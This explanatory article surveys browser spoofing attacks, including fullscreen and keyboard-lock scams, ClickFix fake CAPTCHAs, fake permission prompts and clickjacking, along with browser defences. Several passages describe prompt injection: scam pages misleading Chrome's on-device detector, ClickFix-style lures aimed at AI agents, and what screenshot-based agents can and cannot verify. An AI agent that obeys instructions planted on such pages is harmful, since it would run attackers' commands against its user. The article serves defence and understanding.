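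Leaving fullscreen doesn't always end the attack. On the scam pages Lawrence studied, the next click or keystroke made the browser fullscreen again. He proposed that a site should need more explicit permission to re-enter fullscreen after the user exits manually, and that browsers might refuse fullscreen to sites the user doesn't visit regularly. The second rule would stop many scam pages, but it would also prevent someone from watching their first video on an unfamiliar site in fullscreen.

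Browsers can also end fullscreen mode themselves. Chromium's developers made the browser exit fullscreen whenever a page opened a pop-up window, and avidrissman (2017) proposed doing the same for dialogs. The standard now leaves it to the browser to end any fullscreen session when necessary.

### Taking over the mouse

Pointer lock hides the mouse pointer and sends all mouse movements and clicks to one part of the page. Games use it so players can keep turning without the pointer hitting the edge of the screen. It also works outside fullscreen mode. While the lock is on, the user can't click on another window or move the pointer to the top of the screen to check whether the page is fullscreen.

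A page can also draw its own pointer. W3C's *Pointer Lock 2.0* (2026) lists this as a legitimate use for games that keep the pointer within certain limits. A page that forges a desktop could therefore also draw the pointer that the user moves.

The first lock requires a click or keystroke. A page that releases the lock itself can lock the pointer again without further input, which lets a game switch between its menu and the action. The user must always be able to end the lock, usually by pressing Esc, and it also ends when the window or tab loses focus. W3C's *Pointer Lock 2.0* (2022) requires a new request to fail if it comes immediately after the user has ended the lock, so that a page can't trap someone with repeated requests. Lawrence wanted a similar restriction for fullscreen.

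Under the W3C draft, browsers should explain how to leave, but each browser maker decides the details, including how long to display the explanation.

### Taking over the keyboard

Keyboard lock gives a fullscreen page some of the keys that normally control the browser or operating system. In *Intent to prototype & ship*, Mozilla's developers give the example of Ctrl+W, which makes a character walk forward while crouching in many games but closes the tab in a browser. Google Chrome has had a version of the feature since July 2018, according to Web Platform DX's *Keyboard lock*, and the Fullscreen standard now includes one too. Stachowiak had proposed roughly the opposite, that pages receive fewer keys in fullscreen mode.

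A page that has locked the keyboard can receive Esc, so browsers need another way for users to exit fullscreen. In Google Chrome, the user holds Esc for two seconds, as Chrome for Developers' *Capture Keys with the Keyboard Lock API* explains. Mozilla's developers planned the same kind of long press for Firefox, with a reminder for anyone who taps Esc three times quickly. They also prevent pages from capturing F11 or the equivalent Mac shortcut. The standard recommends a clear notice that the lock is on, but again sets no minimum time for displaying it.

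Other details were still unsettled in 2026. Pieters (2026) pointed out that Esc releases the mouse under the pointer lock draft, but keyboard lock may give Esc to the page. He thought the mouse should stay locked in that case. Pages cannot capture some shortcuts, such as Ctrl+Alt+Delete on Windows, because the operating system handles them. A user who knows that shortcut can always get out, but someone who tries only Esc and sees nothing happen may conclude that the computer has frozen.

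Google tried to make keyboard lock and pointer lock harder to abuse by having Chrome ask users for permission. *PSA* (Xu, 2024) announced the prompt as a defence against technical support scams and other malicious sites that stop people from leaving. After the prompt appeared in Chrome 131, the games site CrazyGames complained that players who chose "never allow" couldn't easily undo the choice, and that those who chose "allow this time" saw the prompt again every second or so in some games.

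Google decided in December 2024 to withdraw the prompt. The following month Xu explained that scammers were not abusing pointer lock heavily, so Google would ask permission only for keyboard lock, and would first run an experiment to check that this prompt caused fewer problems. Google's developer page *The Keyboard Lock and the Pointer Lock APIs require permission from Chrome 131* (Steiner, 2024) still lists both locks as needing permission, probably because nobody has corrected it. In March 2025 a developer found that the prompt in a test version of Chrome had new wording, "Override some keys on your keyboard, like Esc". He doubted that ordinary users would understand why a site wanted this, much as Stachowiak had doubted they would understand a fullscreen prompt.

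### Windows 8 and installed web apps

In all these cases, the page needs a click before it can hide the browser's interface. Internet Explorer in Windows 8 hid most of its interface from the start, following a principle of "content over chrome". On the Microsoft tester's fake PayPal site, even visitors who made the right gesture to call up the browser's controls would have seen forged ones. Lawrence called the demonstration "terrifying stuff" on textslashplain. He wrote that the only thing reducing the danger was the hope that nobody would use the new mode.

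Installed web apps, which are websites the user adds to the computer like ordinary programs, can also remove much of the browser's interface. Microsoft Edge's Window Controls Overlay feature lets them draw in the title bar, the strip at the top of the window where a browser normally puts its controls. The app can then look like any other desktop program, or like a browser with a fake address bar showing any address an attacker chooses.

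An installed web app gives an attacker less of the screen than fullscreen does, and the visitor must first install it, which Lawrence considered a high bar. But people may install a web app more readily than an ordinary program if they think of it as a shortcut to a website.

### A real login page in kiosk mode

In August 2024, researchers at OALABS found criminals using a full-screen window to steal Google passwords without forging anything. The researchers named the method Credential Flusher. It relies on kiosk mode, which IT Brew's *Hackers are tapping a new technique to trick Chrome users into giving up their passwords* (2024) describes as a setting that restricts a device to one full-screen application.

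This attack requires a computer that is already infected, typically with a program called Amadey, so a web page can't start it. Amadey runs a script that opens the browser in kiosk mode on one of Google's real account pages. The script blocks Esc and F11, so the user sees no obvious way to close the window. Schneier on Security's *New Windows Malware Locks Computer in Kiosk Mode* (2024) explains that the attackers aim to annoy people until they enter their password and save it in the browser. A second malicious program, StealC, then takes the password from the browser's saved passwords.

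Checking the address wouldn't help, because the page really is Google's. A password manager would also recognise the site and might offer to fill in the password.

The script doesn't block every key. SC Media reports that the researchers recommended Alt+Tab, Ctrl+Alt+Delete or Ctrl+Shift+Esc to get out, and that a forced restart was another option. Closing the window doesn't remove the malware, though, and StealC can still take any passwords the browser has already saved.

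## Fake system alerts, browser lockers and fake CAPTCHA pages

The criminals behind Credential Flusher used a full-screen page to try to steal passwords. Such a page can also imitate a Windows virus alert to get the visitor to phone a fake support line, or a routine security check to get the visitor to run a harmful command.

### Tech support scams

In a tech support scam, a page shows a virus warning and a phone number to call for help. The warning may carry Microsoft's logo or copy the blue screen that Windows shows after a crash. An older type of scam, known as scareware, told people to download fake antivirus software. Because a tech support scam uses a phone number instead of a download, the browser has no file to inspect.

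The scammer who answers asks the caller to install a remote desktop program and let a "technician" connect. The technician points out errors typical of any Windows computer, then offers to fix them for a few hundred dollars. By then the scammer controls the machine and can install malware or steal files.

Many of these pages are browser lockers, which make it hard to leave. They go fullscreen, intercept some key presses and open one dialog box after another. A script can also open another box when the visitor tries to close the tab. The computer is usually fine, but a visitor who can't close the warning has good reason to doubt that.

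### Measuring the scam in 2015 and 2016

*Dial One for Scam* (Miramirkhani, Starov and Nikiforakis, 2016) was the first systematic study of the business. Its crawler, ROBOVIC (short for "robotic victim"), visited link-shortening services that show advertisements and misspellings of popular web addresses, both of which often led to malicious advertising. Over 36 weeks from September 2015, it found scams at 8,698 domain names, with 1,581 phone numbers. Many of the names were subdomains. Excluding pages on content delivery networks (shared hosting services), the scams used 1,524 separately registered domains.

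Most of the pages (87%) played a repeating alarm or a recorded warning. Google Chrome let users tick a box to stop a page from opening more dialogs, so 49% of the scams padded their messages with blank space to push the box out of view. Some pages drew fake alert boxes at first, then opened real ones when the visitor tried to leave.

The scams were also hard for security companies to find. The researchers ran one copy of ROBOVIC on their university's network and two on commercial cloud services, and all three visited the same addresses at the same time. The university copy found 95.7% of the scam domains, while the two cloud copies together found 7.6%. The researchers concluded that the advertising networks recognised visitors from the cloud and hid the scams from them.

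A combined set of popular blocklists contained only 108 of the 1,524 registrable scam domains, and only 16 of those were listed by the day ROBOVIC first found them. The other 92 were listed an average of 38 days later, although 43% of the scam domains stayed up for no more than three days. Eleven phone number lookup websites and apps together recognised only 27.4% of the scammers' numbers, and some apps listed scammers' numbers as legitimate repair businesses.

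The researchers then phoned 60 scammers, posing as people who knew little about computers, and gave them access to disposable virtual machines. The average call lasted 17 minutes, and the average charge was $290.90.

Miramirkhani and colleagues' estimate of the scammers' income is much less certain. Badly configured servers exposed visitor data for 142 of the scam domains, which received visits from about 1.7 million internet addresses in two months. The researchers assumed that 2% of these visitors paid $290 each, which gives more than $9.7 million. But the 2% comes from research on fake antivirus software, whose victims could pay without talking to anyone, and the number of internet addresses may not match the number of people.

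ROBOVIC also detected only scams that arrived through certain kinds of advertising. *By Hook or by Crook* (2017) describes eight months of looking for them through search engines, which turned up more than 9,000 domains and 3,365 phone numbers. There was almost no overlap with what ROBOVIC found in the same period. Many of the newly found pages were "passive", meaning they looked like the websites of professional repair companies and didn't try to frighten anyone. They stayed online much longer than the aggressive pages.

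### Scam detectors in Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge

Miramirkhani and colleagues proposed a "panic button" in the browser for users who felt threatened by a page. Browser makers have since tried to detect such pages automatically, using AI models that run on the user's computer.

Google added such a detector to Chrome 137 in May 2025. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) explains that it starts when a page does something typical of these scams, such as using keyboard lock. Chrome then passes the page's contents to Gemini Nano, a small language model, which extracts signals such as the page's purpose. Google's Safe Browsing service combines these signals with other information about the site to decide whether it looks like a scam. If it does, Chrome shows a full-page warning.

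Running the model on the user's computer deals with two problems that ROBOVIC exposed. The detector sees the page the user sees, so a scam can't evade it by hiding from cloud services. It also doesn't have to wait for a crawler to find the page. Google found that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, whereas the average scam address in the 2016 study lasted about 11 days. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Google's covers malicious sites in general and ROBOVIC checked each address only once a day.

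Chrome sends the model's findings to Safe Browsing only for users who have chosen Enhanced Protection. Everyone else benefits later, when Google adds the newly found sites to its blocklists. The model never checks a page that avoids every trigger. Because the model reads text that the scammer wrote, the page could also include instructions meant to mislead it, a form of prompt injection. Bawa and colleagues said they were studying prompt injection and "timing bypass", which presumably means showing the scam only after the check.

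Microsoft's Scareware blocker uses a computer vision model to recognise fullscreen scams by their appearance, according to Microsoft's *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025). By October 2025, Microsoft had turned it on by default on computers with more than 2 GB of memory and four processor cores. Users of the preview version reported fake blue screens, fake control panels, and fake police pages that demanded payment to unlock the computer.

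Microsoft says the preview protected people from new scams hours or even days before they appeared on global blocklists. Each user report also protected another 50 people on average, because Microsoft passed it on to SmartScreen, its blocklist service. But reporting took time, and in one police scam, 30% of the intended victims had seen the page before the first report arrived. Microsoft had improved the process by the time the same scam returned on another site, and SmartScreen began blocking it after 5% of the intended victims had seen it.

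Edge 142 shortened the delay further with a sensor that can alert SmartScreen as soon as the model flags a page as suspicious. The sensor sends no screenshot with the alert, according to Microsoft's *Scareware blocker*.

These results are encouraging, but the fall from 30% to 5% is based on two appearances of one scam. Neither company's announcement gives the share of scams its detector catches or the number of legitimate pages it blocks. A fullscreen game with loud warnings would be a good test for such false positives.

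### How ClickFix works

A ClickFix page shows a small problem, offers a fix, and gets the visitor to run the attacker's command. This takes only a few seconds, so the victim has less time for second thoughts than when calling a support line.

Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) describes how a fake CAPTCHA page works. The visitor arrives from an email, an advertisement or a hacked website and sees an imitation of a familiar check, such as Google's reCAPTCHA or Cloudflare's box labelled "Verify you are human". When the visitor ticks the box, the page plays a short animation and copies a command to the clipboard. It then tells the visitor, as if these were further steps of the check, to press the Windows key and R, paste the clipboard's contents and press Enter. The key combination opens the Run dialog, a small window for starting programs, so the pasted command runs and downloads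 malware.

Many of these commands include a phrase such as "I am not a robot" and a made-up verification number, so the pasted text looks like part of the check. Microsoft thinks attackers chose the Run dialog because most people don't know what it is for. Early versions sent people to Windows Terminal or PowerShell, two programs for typing commands, but Terminal warns users who paste several lines at once, which may have put off enough victims to make attackers switch.

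Microsoft first saw the technique between March and June 2024. In one campaign that May, criminals sent tens of thousands of emails about invoices and payments to organisations in the United States and Canada. The attachment opened a picture of a Word document with an error message and a button labelled "How to fix".

Fake human checks later became the usual lure. Recorded Future's *ClickFix Campaigns Targeting Windows and macOS* (2026) identified five clusters of activity that differed in theme and infrastructure but all used one. Ready-made kits probably help explain the similarity. Microsoft found sellers charging $200 to $1,500 a month for kits that build the page and the command, with a choice of templates and languages.

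Mac users get a version that uses Terminal. In a campaign that began in May 2025, the command kept prompting for the computer's password until the victim typed the right one, then used it to get past macOS's protections. The page mistakenly gave Mac users the Windows instructions. Microsoft (2026) describes a later Mac campaign that used a name generator to produce domains in bulk. Its servers had begun to check each visitor before showing the lure, which hides it from security scanners, much as the advertising networks hid scams from ROBOVIC's cloud copies.

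### Why download checks miss it

Browsers inspect the files they download, but a ClickFix page gives the browser no file to inspect. The page only copies text to the clipboard, as any ordinary "Copy" button does. The user later starts a program that comes with Windows, and that program downloads the malware outside the browser. Security software can't simply block these Windows programs, because administrators use them every day. The malware often runs in memory, so there may be no program file on the disk to scan either.

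SmartScreen can still block the page if Microsoft already knows about it, and antivirus software can examine the command as it runs. Recorded Future notes that ClickFix leaves little evidence behind, but Windows keeps a history of the commands people run from the Run dialog. Microsoft's researchers collected malicious commands from these histories and blocked the domains those commands contacted. They started this work because, in early 2025, people were still running ClickFix commands each month on thousands of devices that already had advanced security software.

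Organisations can also switch off the Windows+R shortcut, which opens the Run dialog, as Krebs on Security's *ClickFix* (2025) points out. One reader saw no compelling reason for the dialog to accept pasted text, but another replied that removing the function would "break my life". Disabling the dialog would suit an office whose staff never use it, but attackers could go back to asking people to open Terminal.

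### What the growth figures measure

The best-known statistic about ClickFix is a 517% rise in attacks, which Infosecurity Magazine's *ClickFix Attacks Surge 517% in 2025* (2025) took from the Slovak security company ESET. The headline is misleading because the figure doesn't cover most of 2025. ESET (2025) compared the period from December 2024 to May 2025 with the second half of 2024.

ClickFix detections also started from a low base. ESET counted them under a single name, HTML/FakeCaptcha, and said the threat had been "virtually nonexistent" a year earlier. ClickFix's share of all attacks ESET blocked in those six months is more informative. It was nearly 8%, second only to phishing.

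ESET's next two reports show how quickly the numbers can change:

| Period | ESET's HTML/FakeCaptcha detections |
|---|---|
| December 2024 to May 2025 | Up 517% on the previous half-year |
| Second half of 2025 | "Nearly vanished" |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Up 108%, but still below early 2025 |

The collapse followed an international operation in May 2025 against Lumma Stealer, a password-stealing program that criminals often spread through ClickFix. ESET's detections of Lumma fell by 86% at about the same time, so the two declines are probably connected. But detections can also fall because attackers have changed their pages and the old detection no longer matches them. In August 2025, Microsoft was still describing ClickFix campaigns that targeted thousands of devices every day. ESET thinks its figures understate the problem, because its products detect other stages of the attack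 under dozens of other names.

Investigations of actual break-ins avoid some of these problems. Microsoft reports that 28% of the breaches its incident response team handled began with phishing or social engineering, and that attackers were now using ClickFix heavily. But the 28% covers every kind of deception, so it doesn't measure how many break-ins ClickFix caused.

### Crash screens, broken extensions and fake AI advice

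Attackers have kept changing the problem that the visitor is supposed to fix. The earliest lures included a copy of Google Chrome's "Aw, Snap!" crash page. ESET (2026) lists newer ones, including fake blue screens and document viewers that seem to have frozen. Crashes are useful to imitate because people expect a crashed program to look wrong and to need an unusual fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *"PromptFix" Attacks Could Supercharge Agentic AI Threats* reports that Guardio, a security company, has tried the technique on AI agents.

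One variant, CrashFix, uses a browser extension, which gives the attacker more power than a web page would. The extension posed as an ad blocker and was available in the official Chrome Web Store. It did nothing suspicious for an hour after installation, which made people less likely to connect it with what followed. It then displayed a message that the browser had stopped abnormally and offered to run a scan. The scan produced a fake security warning with the usual instructions to run a command. If the victim restarted the browser instead, the message kept coming back until they removed the extension.

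Another variant, which ESET calls AI-fix, exploits people's trust in chatbots. Attackers use the publishing features of AI services, such as Anthropic's Artifacts and Microsoft's Copilot Pages, to post instructions for fixing a computer problem that doesn't exist. The reader assumes that the AI wrote the instructions, which contain an ordinary ClickFix command.

ConsentFix works without a command. A fake check on a hacked website sends the visitor through a real Microsoft login, which produces a web address containing an authorisation code. The visitor then has to paste this address into the attacker's page, supposedly to complete the check, and the attacker exchanges the code for access to the visitor's Microsoft account. People who are already logged in may not have to enter a password or a one-time code, so they have even less reason to suspect they are giving anything away. A passkey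 wouldn't help, because the login takes place on Microsoft's own site.

### Why checking the address doesn't help

A fake Google login window works only if the visitor believes it belongs to Google, so the real address bar contains evidence against it. A fake virus alert works no matter which website the visitor thinks they have reached, because the alert is supposed to come from Windows, which has no web address to check. A frightened visitor who sees an unfamiliar domain in the address bar may conclude that the site infected the computer.

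Checking the address doesn't help against a fake human check either. Cloudflare's real checks appear on all kinds of sites, so a fake one doesn't look out of place on any domain. If the website has been hacked, its domain is also the correct one. Microsoft describes a group that has been breaking into legitimate sites since March 2025. Visitors briefly see the page they wanted before a fake Cloudflare check replaces it. With AI-fix, the address shows the genuine domain of a well-known AI company.

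Instead, people have to judge the instructions on the page. Center for Internet Security's *ClickFix* (2025) notes that the technique exploits people's familiarity with CAPTCHAs. Years of solving them have taught people to follow odd instructions without asking why. But a real CAPTCHA never requires anyone to open a system window and paste something into it, so anyone who knows this can recognise the fake whatever the address bar shows. This rule helps less against AI-fix, because many legitimate help pages also include instructions to paste a command into Terminal.

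## How browsers place permission prompts and dialogs

A genuine CAPTCHA is part of a web page, so the browser can't mark it as its own. But the browser does draw permission prompts, which ask whether a site may use something like the camera or the user's location, and its designers decide where they go. A prompt has to name the site, describe the request and offer at least two buttons, which is too much to fit in the strip above the line of death. Most of the prompt therefore overlaps the viewport, where a page can draw a copy of it.

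### Prompts that overlap the line

Engineers deal with this by making the prompt overlap both areas. Alqabandi (2021) set out the rule in *UI Security*, a post on the Microsoft Browser Vulnerability Research blog. Prompts from the browser should always cross the line of death, because a page can copy the part of a prompt below the line but can't draw the part above it. Elements that the browser draws on a page's behalf, such as drop-down menus, colour pickers and autofill suggestions, should never cross the line.

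The second half of the rule matters because the page influences when and where these elements appear and what they contain. If they could extend above the line, a page could use them to cover the address bar.

Alqabandi found a way to use Chromium's autofill list to cover important parts of the browser's interface with an attacker's text. The list normally contains things the user has typed into earlier forms. Alqabandi's page filled in and submitted a form by itself, which added the attacker's text to the list. An invisible input field covered the page, so the list appeared as soon as the visitor clicked anywhere, and another bug kept it on the screen. The trick looked less convincing in Edge, which labelled the list as saved data.

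These bugs usually occur because the browser miscalculates which part of the page is visible. For example, if a form field has scrolled partly out of view, its suggestions can appear on top of the toolbar.

Alqabandi found that a page could push the browser's list of autofill suggestions entirely off the screen. A visitor who followed instructions to press the down arrow and then Enter would unknowingly select a suggestion, filling hidden fields with saved personal details.

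Nothing from a page can appear above the line, with one odd exception. remyhax.xyz's *Crossing the Line of Death* describes how a developer's coding mistake left a green padlock above the line through burn-in, the discoloration caused by uneven use of a screen's pixels over time. The padlock existed only in the screen hardware, so it didn't appear in screenshots and couldn't have fooled an AI agent that reads them.

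### Google Chrome's arrow

Google Chrome used to connect its prompts to the address bar with a small arrow that crossed the line between the browser's interface and the web page. textslashplain shows that these arrows were inconsistent. The Page Info panel overlapped the line, and its arrow pointed to the padlock. The permission prompt only touched the line, and its arrow pointed to the bottom of the address bar. Some dialogs that asked for a username and password had no arrow. By version 70, the arrow seemed to have disappeared from all of Chrome's prompts.

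Some sites had started to draw arrows on their own fake prompts. A page can copy everything except the few pixels of the arrow's tip that extend into the browser's toolbar, so users would have had to notice those pixels to tell a real prompt from a fake. Lawrence expected most people to miss them. He didn't test this, but Harbach and Johnson's later findings on position support him.

### Why a site would fake a permission prompt

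Clicking "Allow" on a fake permission prompt doesn't give the site access to anything. Chromium's guide for engineers concludes that such a copy can't do much harm.

Lawrence explains in a footnote on textslashplain that a fake prompt lets a site keep asking after the visitor clicks "Block". On the real prompt, that click would make the browser stop the site from asking again. When the visitor clicks "Allow" on the fake, the site immediately brings up the real prompt. The visitor will probably agree again, having just agreed to the same request.

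Chrome also blocks a site's requests temporarily, initially for a week, after a visitor closes the prompt three times without answering, according to Chrome for Developers' *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026). These limits protect people from repeated requests, but they also make a fake prompt more useful to a site that wants to keep asking.

Chromium's developers worry more about a page covering part of a real prompt. If an attacker covered the site's name with a different one, the visitor might click "Allow" on purpose but give access to the wrong site. A similar attack worked in Firefox until version 1.0.1 fixed the problem. Mozilla (2005) credits Michael Krax with showing that a window containing misleading text could partly cover a real security dialog, so that the two looked like one. The visitor would read the attacker's text and then click the real "Allow" button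 below it. A window border ran through the middle of the apparent dialog, but Mozilla thought some users wouldn't notice.

The Chromium guide also calls an attacker who can cover the fullscreen notice "very powerful". That is hard to reconcile with Chromium's fullscreen FAQ, which treats such bugs as low priority.

### Dialogs that name their source

Chromium's developers avoid putting a site's own words in permission prompts. People often propose letting a site explain in the prompt why it wants access, but an attacker could use the explanation to mislead visitors.

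JavaScript dialogs, an older feature, display a site's own words. A page can open a small box to show a message, ask a yes-or-no question or request text. Because the browser draws the box, visitors may think the message comes from the browser, so Chrome puts a line such as "example.com says" at the top.

This label was less helpful when the message came from a frame belonging to another site, such as an advertisement, because Chrome displayed "An embedded page on this page says" without naming the other site. Carlos IL (2020), in *Intent to Remove*, called this confusing and said that sites had used it to pretend that messages came from Chrome or a different website. Carlos IL proposed stopping frames from other origins from opening these dialogs.

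Chrome for Developers' *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 91* (2021) announced that Chrome would block alert, confirm and prompt dialogs from frames at a different origin than the main page. In June, Ibarra Lopez's *Request for Deprecation Trial* (2021) asked for a trial period, which lets sites keep a feature temporarily while they replace it. When Chrome began blocking the dialogs, legitimate sites broke too. CodePen, a site where programmers share code, runs each user's code in a frame at another origin so that it can't interfere with the rest of the site, and its users' dialogs stopped working. After complaints from other sites, Google postponed the change until 2022, according to Frontend Focus. At Mozilla, Baron's *consider removing support for dialogs (window.alert/confirm/prompt) from cross-origin subframes* had suggested that Firefox follow Chrome if the change didn't break too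 many websites.

Besides improving security, Google hoped to make the dialogs "more recognizable as part of the website rather than the browser", according to TechRadar's *Google reverses embarrassing website-breaking Chrome update*. Chrome for Developers' *Chromium policy on JavaScript dialogs* goes further, advising sites not to use them and to ask for input with an HTML element that puts the dialog in the page itself. This seems sensible, because a site's message gains undeserved authority when it appears in the browser's own window.

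A prompt also needs to give people enough information to decide. *Security Surfaces* (text/plain) discusses a complaint that Windows File Explorer cut off the destination of a shortcut file after 260 characters. Lawrence replied that a separate security warning is where people decide whether to open the file. That warning doesn't show the destination and only advises people not to open files from sources they don't trust. A reader objected that the warning doesn't give people what they need to judge the source either, and Lawrence agreed.

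### Oversized mouse cursors

Pages can replace the mouse pointer with a picture. Some pages used this to trap people by showing the pointer away from its real position, so that a click aimed at one of the browser's buttons could miss.

Chromium's developers responded with a size limit, planned for version 75 in June 2019. The browser would stop a custom cursor larger than 32 by 32 pixels from extending over its own interface. Smaller cursors could still extend over it, but Alqabandi thought they were too small for any reasonable attack.

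Alqabandi's post also describes how a page could get around the limit by loading the oversized cursor in a frame that started above the visible part of the page. Chromium treated the hidden part of the frame as visible, so it didn't detect that the cursor was covering the toolbar. Its developers fixed the bug by measuring the visible area of the outermost page instead.

### Delays before a prompt accepts a click

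Users can accidentally answer even a correctly placed prompt. Ruderman (2004) demonstrated this in *Race conditions in security dialogs* with a page that asked visitors to type the word "only" to prove they were human. As soon as they typed the "n", the page tried to install software, and the browser displayed a dialog with "Yes" and "No" buttons. When they typed the "y", that keystroke activated the "Yes" button.

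In another version, the page persuaded visitors to double-click a particular spot. The first click opened the dialog, and the second landed on "Yes". Ruderman reported such vulnerabilities in Mozilla's browser, Internet Explorer and Opera. An AI agent could make a similar mistake if a prompt appeared between its screenshot and its click.

Firefox's developers kept the dangerous button inactive for the first three seconds. Chromium's developers use a similar delay for full-page warnings and about half a second for smaller dialogs. The shorter delay is less annoying but gives people less time to notice that the screen has changed.

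Ruderman had pushed for Firefox's delay but later doubted it. In *Replace delay in security dialogs with something else*, Ruderman pointed out that the delay wasted the time of people who installed many extensions and might be less secure than expected, because users don't always look at the screen. Someone learning a new keyboard layout, for example, might be watching the keys.

A user can also hold down a key for longer than the delay. text/plain's *Attacker Techniques* (2024) describes a method published by the security researcher Paulos Yibelo, in which a page persuades the visitor to hold down Enter. The browser treats the keypress as permission to open a pop-up window, then passes the keypress to a sensitive button in that window, such as one that grants access to an account. Yibelo's attack targeted buttons on other websites, but attackers have long used similar tricks on browser prompts.

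Lawrence advises websites to keep such buttons inactive until the user has released all keys and had time to read the question, and to restart the wait if the window moves or comes to the front. He and Alqabandi recommend making the safe choice the default. When Alqabandi pressed Enter as soon as a location prompt appeared, the browser selected "Block".

Another defence is to require two clicks in different places, since it is harder to trick a user into making both than into making one. Alqabandi adds that a page shouldn't be able to open the same prompt repeatedly in a short time, and that each prompt should ideally require a new action from the user.

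Chromium's guide acknowledges that many parts of the browser remain vulnerable to clickjacking despite these measures. In clickjacking, an attacker tricks people into clicking something they didn't mean to. Websites have mostly controlled the problem in their own pages, but browser developers haven't dealt with it systematically in the browser's interface.

### Fake password managers

Password managers often run as browser extensions, whose windows mostly appear over the viewport. Anliker, Lain and Capkun (2025), in *Phishing Attacks against Password Manager Browser Extensions*, tested whether a page could use this to steal a master password, which unlocks all the stored passwords. They imitated four password managers in their locked state, when users expect to enter the master password.

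The phishing simulation had 29,800 participants and detected just over 400 instances of the selected password managers among them. More than 30% of these users entered their master password. For one password manager, the figure was 58%.

The percentages apply only to the roughly 1% of participants whose password managers the researchers detected. The 58% is even less certain, because it covers only the users of one product. Even so, more than 120 people entered a password that could expose all their other accounts.

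The result complicates the advice to rely on a password manager against phishing. The manager's address check doesn't protect the master password, because the user types that by hand. If people could unlock the manager only outside the browser, for example with a fingerprint, they would have less reason to type the master password into a page.

A page can also misuse the real password manager. Many managers insert buttons or menus into the page to fill in passwords, and CERT/CC warns that the page's scripts can make these elements invisible without disabling them. The page can then trick visitors into clicking them, for example while trying to close a cookie notice. The attack resembles Alqabandi's hidden autofill list, but it exploits an extension's controls rather than the browser's own.

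### A browser-controlled button inside the page

Google has since tried almost the opposite of Alqabandi's rule by putting one of the browser's own controls inside the page. A site that needs the user's location can include a button that the browser draws and monitors. Clicking it opens the usual permission prompt if the site doesn't already have access.

Chrome for Developers' *Rethink web permissions* explains that people often refuse permission requests because they can't tell why a site wants access at that moment. A location button beside a map makes the purpose clearer without letting the site write its own explanation inside the browser's prompt.

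A page can draw a copy of this button, but the copy can only request the ordinary prompt. Disguising the real button is a greater concern, because the browser treats a click on it as strong evidence that the user wants to share something.

The browser restricts how the page can present the permission button. In the earlier, more general version, the browser also supplied the button's text, according to Chrome for Developers' *An origin trial for a new HTML &lt;permission&gt; element*. In the 2026 version, the text must contrast clearly with the background, typically by a ratio of at least 3:1, and the colours can't be transparent. The browser sets minimum and maximum sizes, prevents negative margins from pulling the button under other content, and blocks most kinds of distortion.

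Frontend Masters' *The Enforced Accessibility of the Geolocation Element* tested a white geolocation button on a white background. The button is invisible, but clicking it no longer gives the site the user's location. Orange text on white also fails, so a designer could unintentionally make a button that looks normal but doesn't work. Chrome reports the problem in its developer tools but doesn't list the rules.

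matuzo.at's *Introduction to the new HTML element &lt;geolocation&gt;* couldn't confirm some of the restrictions, including the contrast check. The two tests don't necessarily conflict. Chrome may leave a badly styled button looking exactly as the page specified and only stop it from working.

The button also changes what happens after a refusal. If the visitor has blocked location access, clicking the button opens a window that offers to restore it. The site therefore gets another chance to ask, but it can't open the window without that click.

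Google tested the general version, called the permission element, in Chrome 126 to 143. The property site Immobiliare.it saw 20% more successful location requests. ZapImóveis, another participant, reported that among users who had blocked access and were then shown the button, 54.4% restored access. Zoom's camera and microphone errors fell by 46.9%.

These results suggest that the button helps people who want to share something. They don't show whether it helps people refuse a dishonest site, because they come from companies that wanted access and measured only how often they got it.

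Apple and Mozilla objected that using one element to handle every permission was too complicated, so Google split it into separate elements. The geolocation element, which also passes the location directly to the site, arrived in Chrome 144 in January 2026. At the same time, Google began a trial of a similar button for the camera and microphone.

In November 2025, Chromium's announcement of the geolocation element listed Mozilla's position as positive but listed none for WebKit, the engine behind Safari. The matuzo.at article describes both Mozilla's and WebKit's positions as positive. It lists support for the element only in Chrome 144 and later. Google doesn't support the element in WebViews inside Android apps. In June 2026, MDN's *&lt;geolocation&gt;* still marked some of the element's settings as experimental.

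Before the launch, Yoav Weiss of Shopify, one of its approvers, reported concerns from a web standards meeting that the design restrictions might be too strict and could discourage sites from using the element. Sites that use it can include an ordinary button for browsers that don't support it. The page draws that button without any of the restrictions, so visitors can't easily tell which kind they are clicking.

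## What a screenshot-reading agent sees

A person who doubts a login window can look around the rest of the screen, or drag the window and watch what happens. A screenshot-reading agent sees only the screenshots that the software around it takes. Some show the whole desktop, while others leave out the real address bar.

### Capture, decide, act, capture again

The agent consists of an AI model, which chooses the actions, and an ordinary program, which carries them out. In the setup Google describes for its Gemini models, the program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as a click at a particular position or some text to type. The program performs the action in the browser, takes a new screenshot and sends it back. This repeats until the model replies without an action.

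The model has no direct access to the browser, so it receives only what the program sends. The developer who writes the program decides what to include, usually by following the model company's instructions.

### Three kinds of capture

Some programs capture the whole desktop, as the screenshot action in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* does. Anthropic's example setup is a virtual Linux desktop with a panel and programs such as Firefox, so the screenshot includes the real address bar as well as the page.

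Other programs capture only the viewport, which is the page without the browser's tabs and toolbar. They do this by controlling the browser through a software library such as Playwright. Any address bar in the picture must be part of the page. Any floating login window must be too, because Playwright treats a genuine pop-up as a separate page and leaves it out.

The third arrangement adds the page's address as text. According to Google's *Computer Use model and tool*, the program sends back "a new screenshot of the GUI and the current URL". Google's sample code gets the URL from the browser, so the page can't change it by drawing something else on the screen.

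OpenAI's computer tool works with either kind of image, and OpenAI gives developers instructions for both a Playwright browser and a full Linux desktop. The reply that OpenAI documents contains a screenshot but has no field for the page's address (the "image_url" field holds the screenshot itself). Microsoft's sample code for the same kind of loop also returns "just the screenshot".

OpenAI now recommends letting GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, write short scripts instead. A script that uses Playwright can get the URL from the browser, but only if the model includes that step.

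Anthropic also offers the *Browser use tool* for tasks that stay within web pages. Its replies can list each tab's title and URL and show which tab is active. The page sets the title, but the URL comes from the browser.

| Setup that the company documents | What the agent can see | Does the reply include the URL as text? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, computer use | Whole desktop | No |
| Anthropic, browser use | Page contents | Yes, for each tab |
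| Google, browser | Viewport | Yes |
| OpenAI, computer tool with Playwright | Viewport | No |
| OpenAI, computer tool with a Linux desktop | Whole desktop | No |
| OpenAI, model-written scripts | Whatever the script captures | Only if the script returns it |

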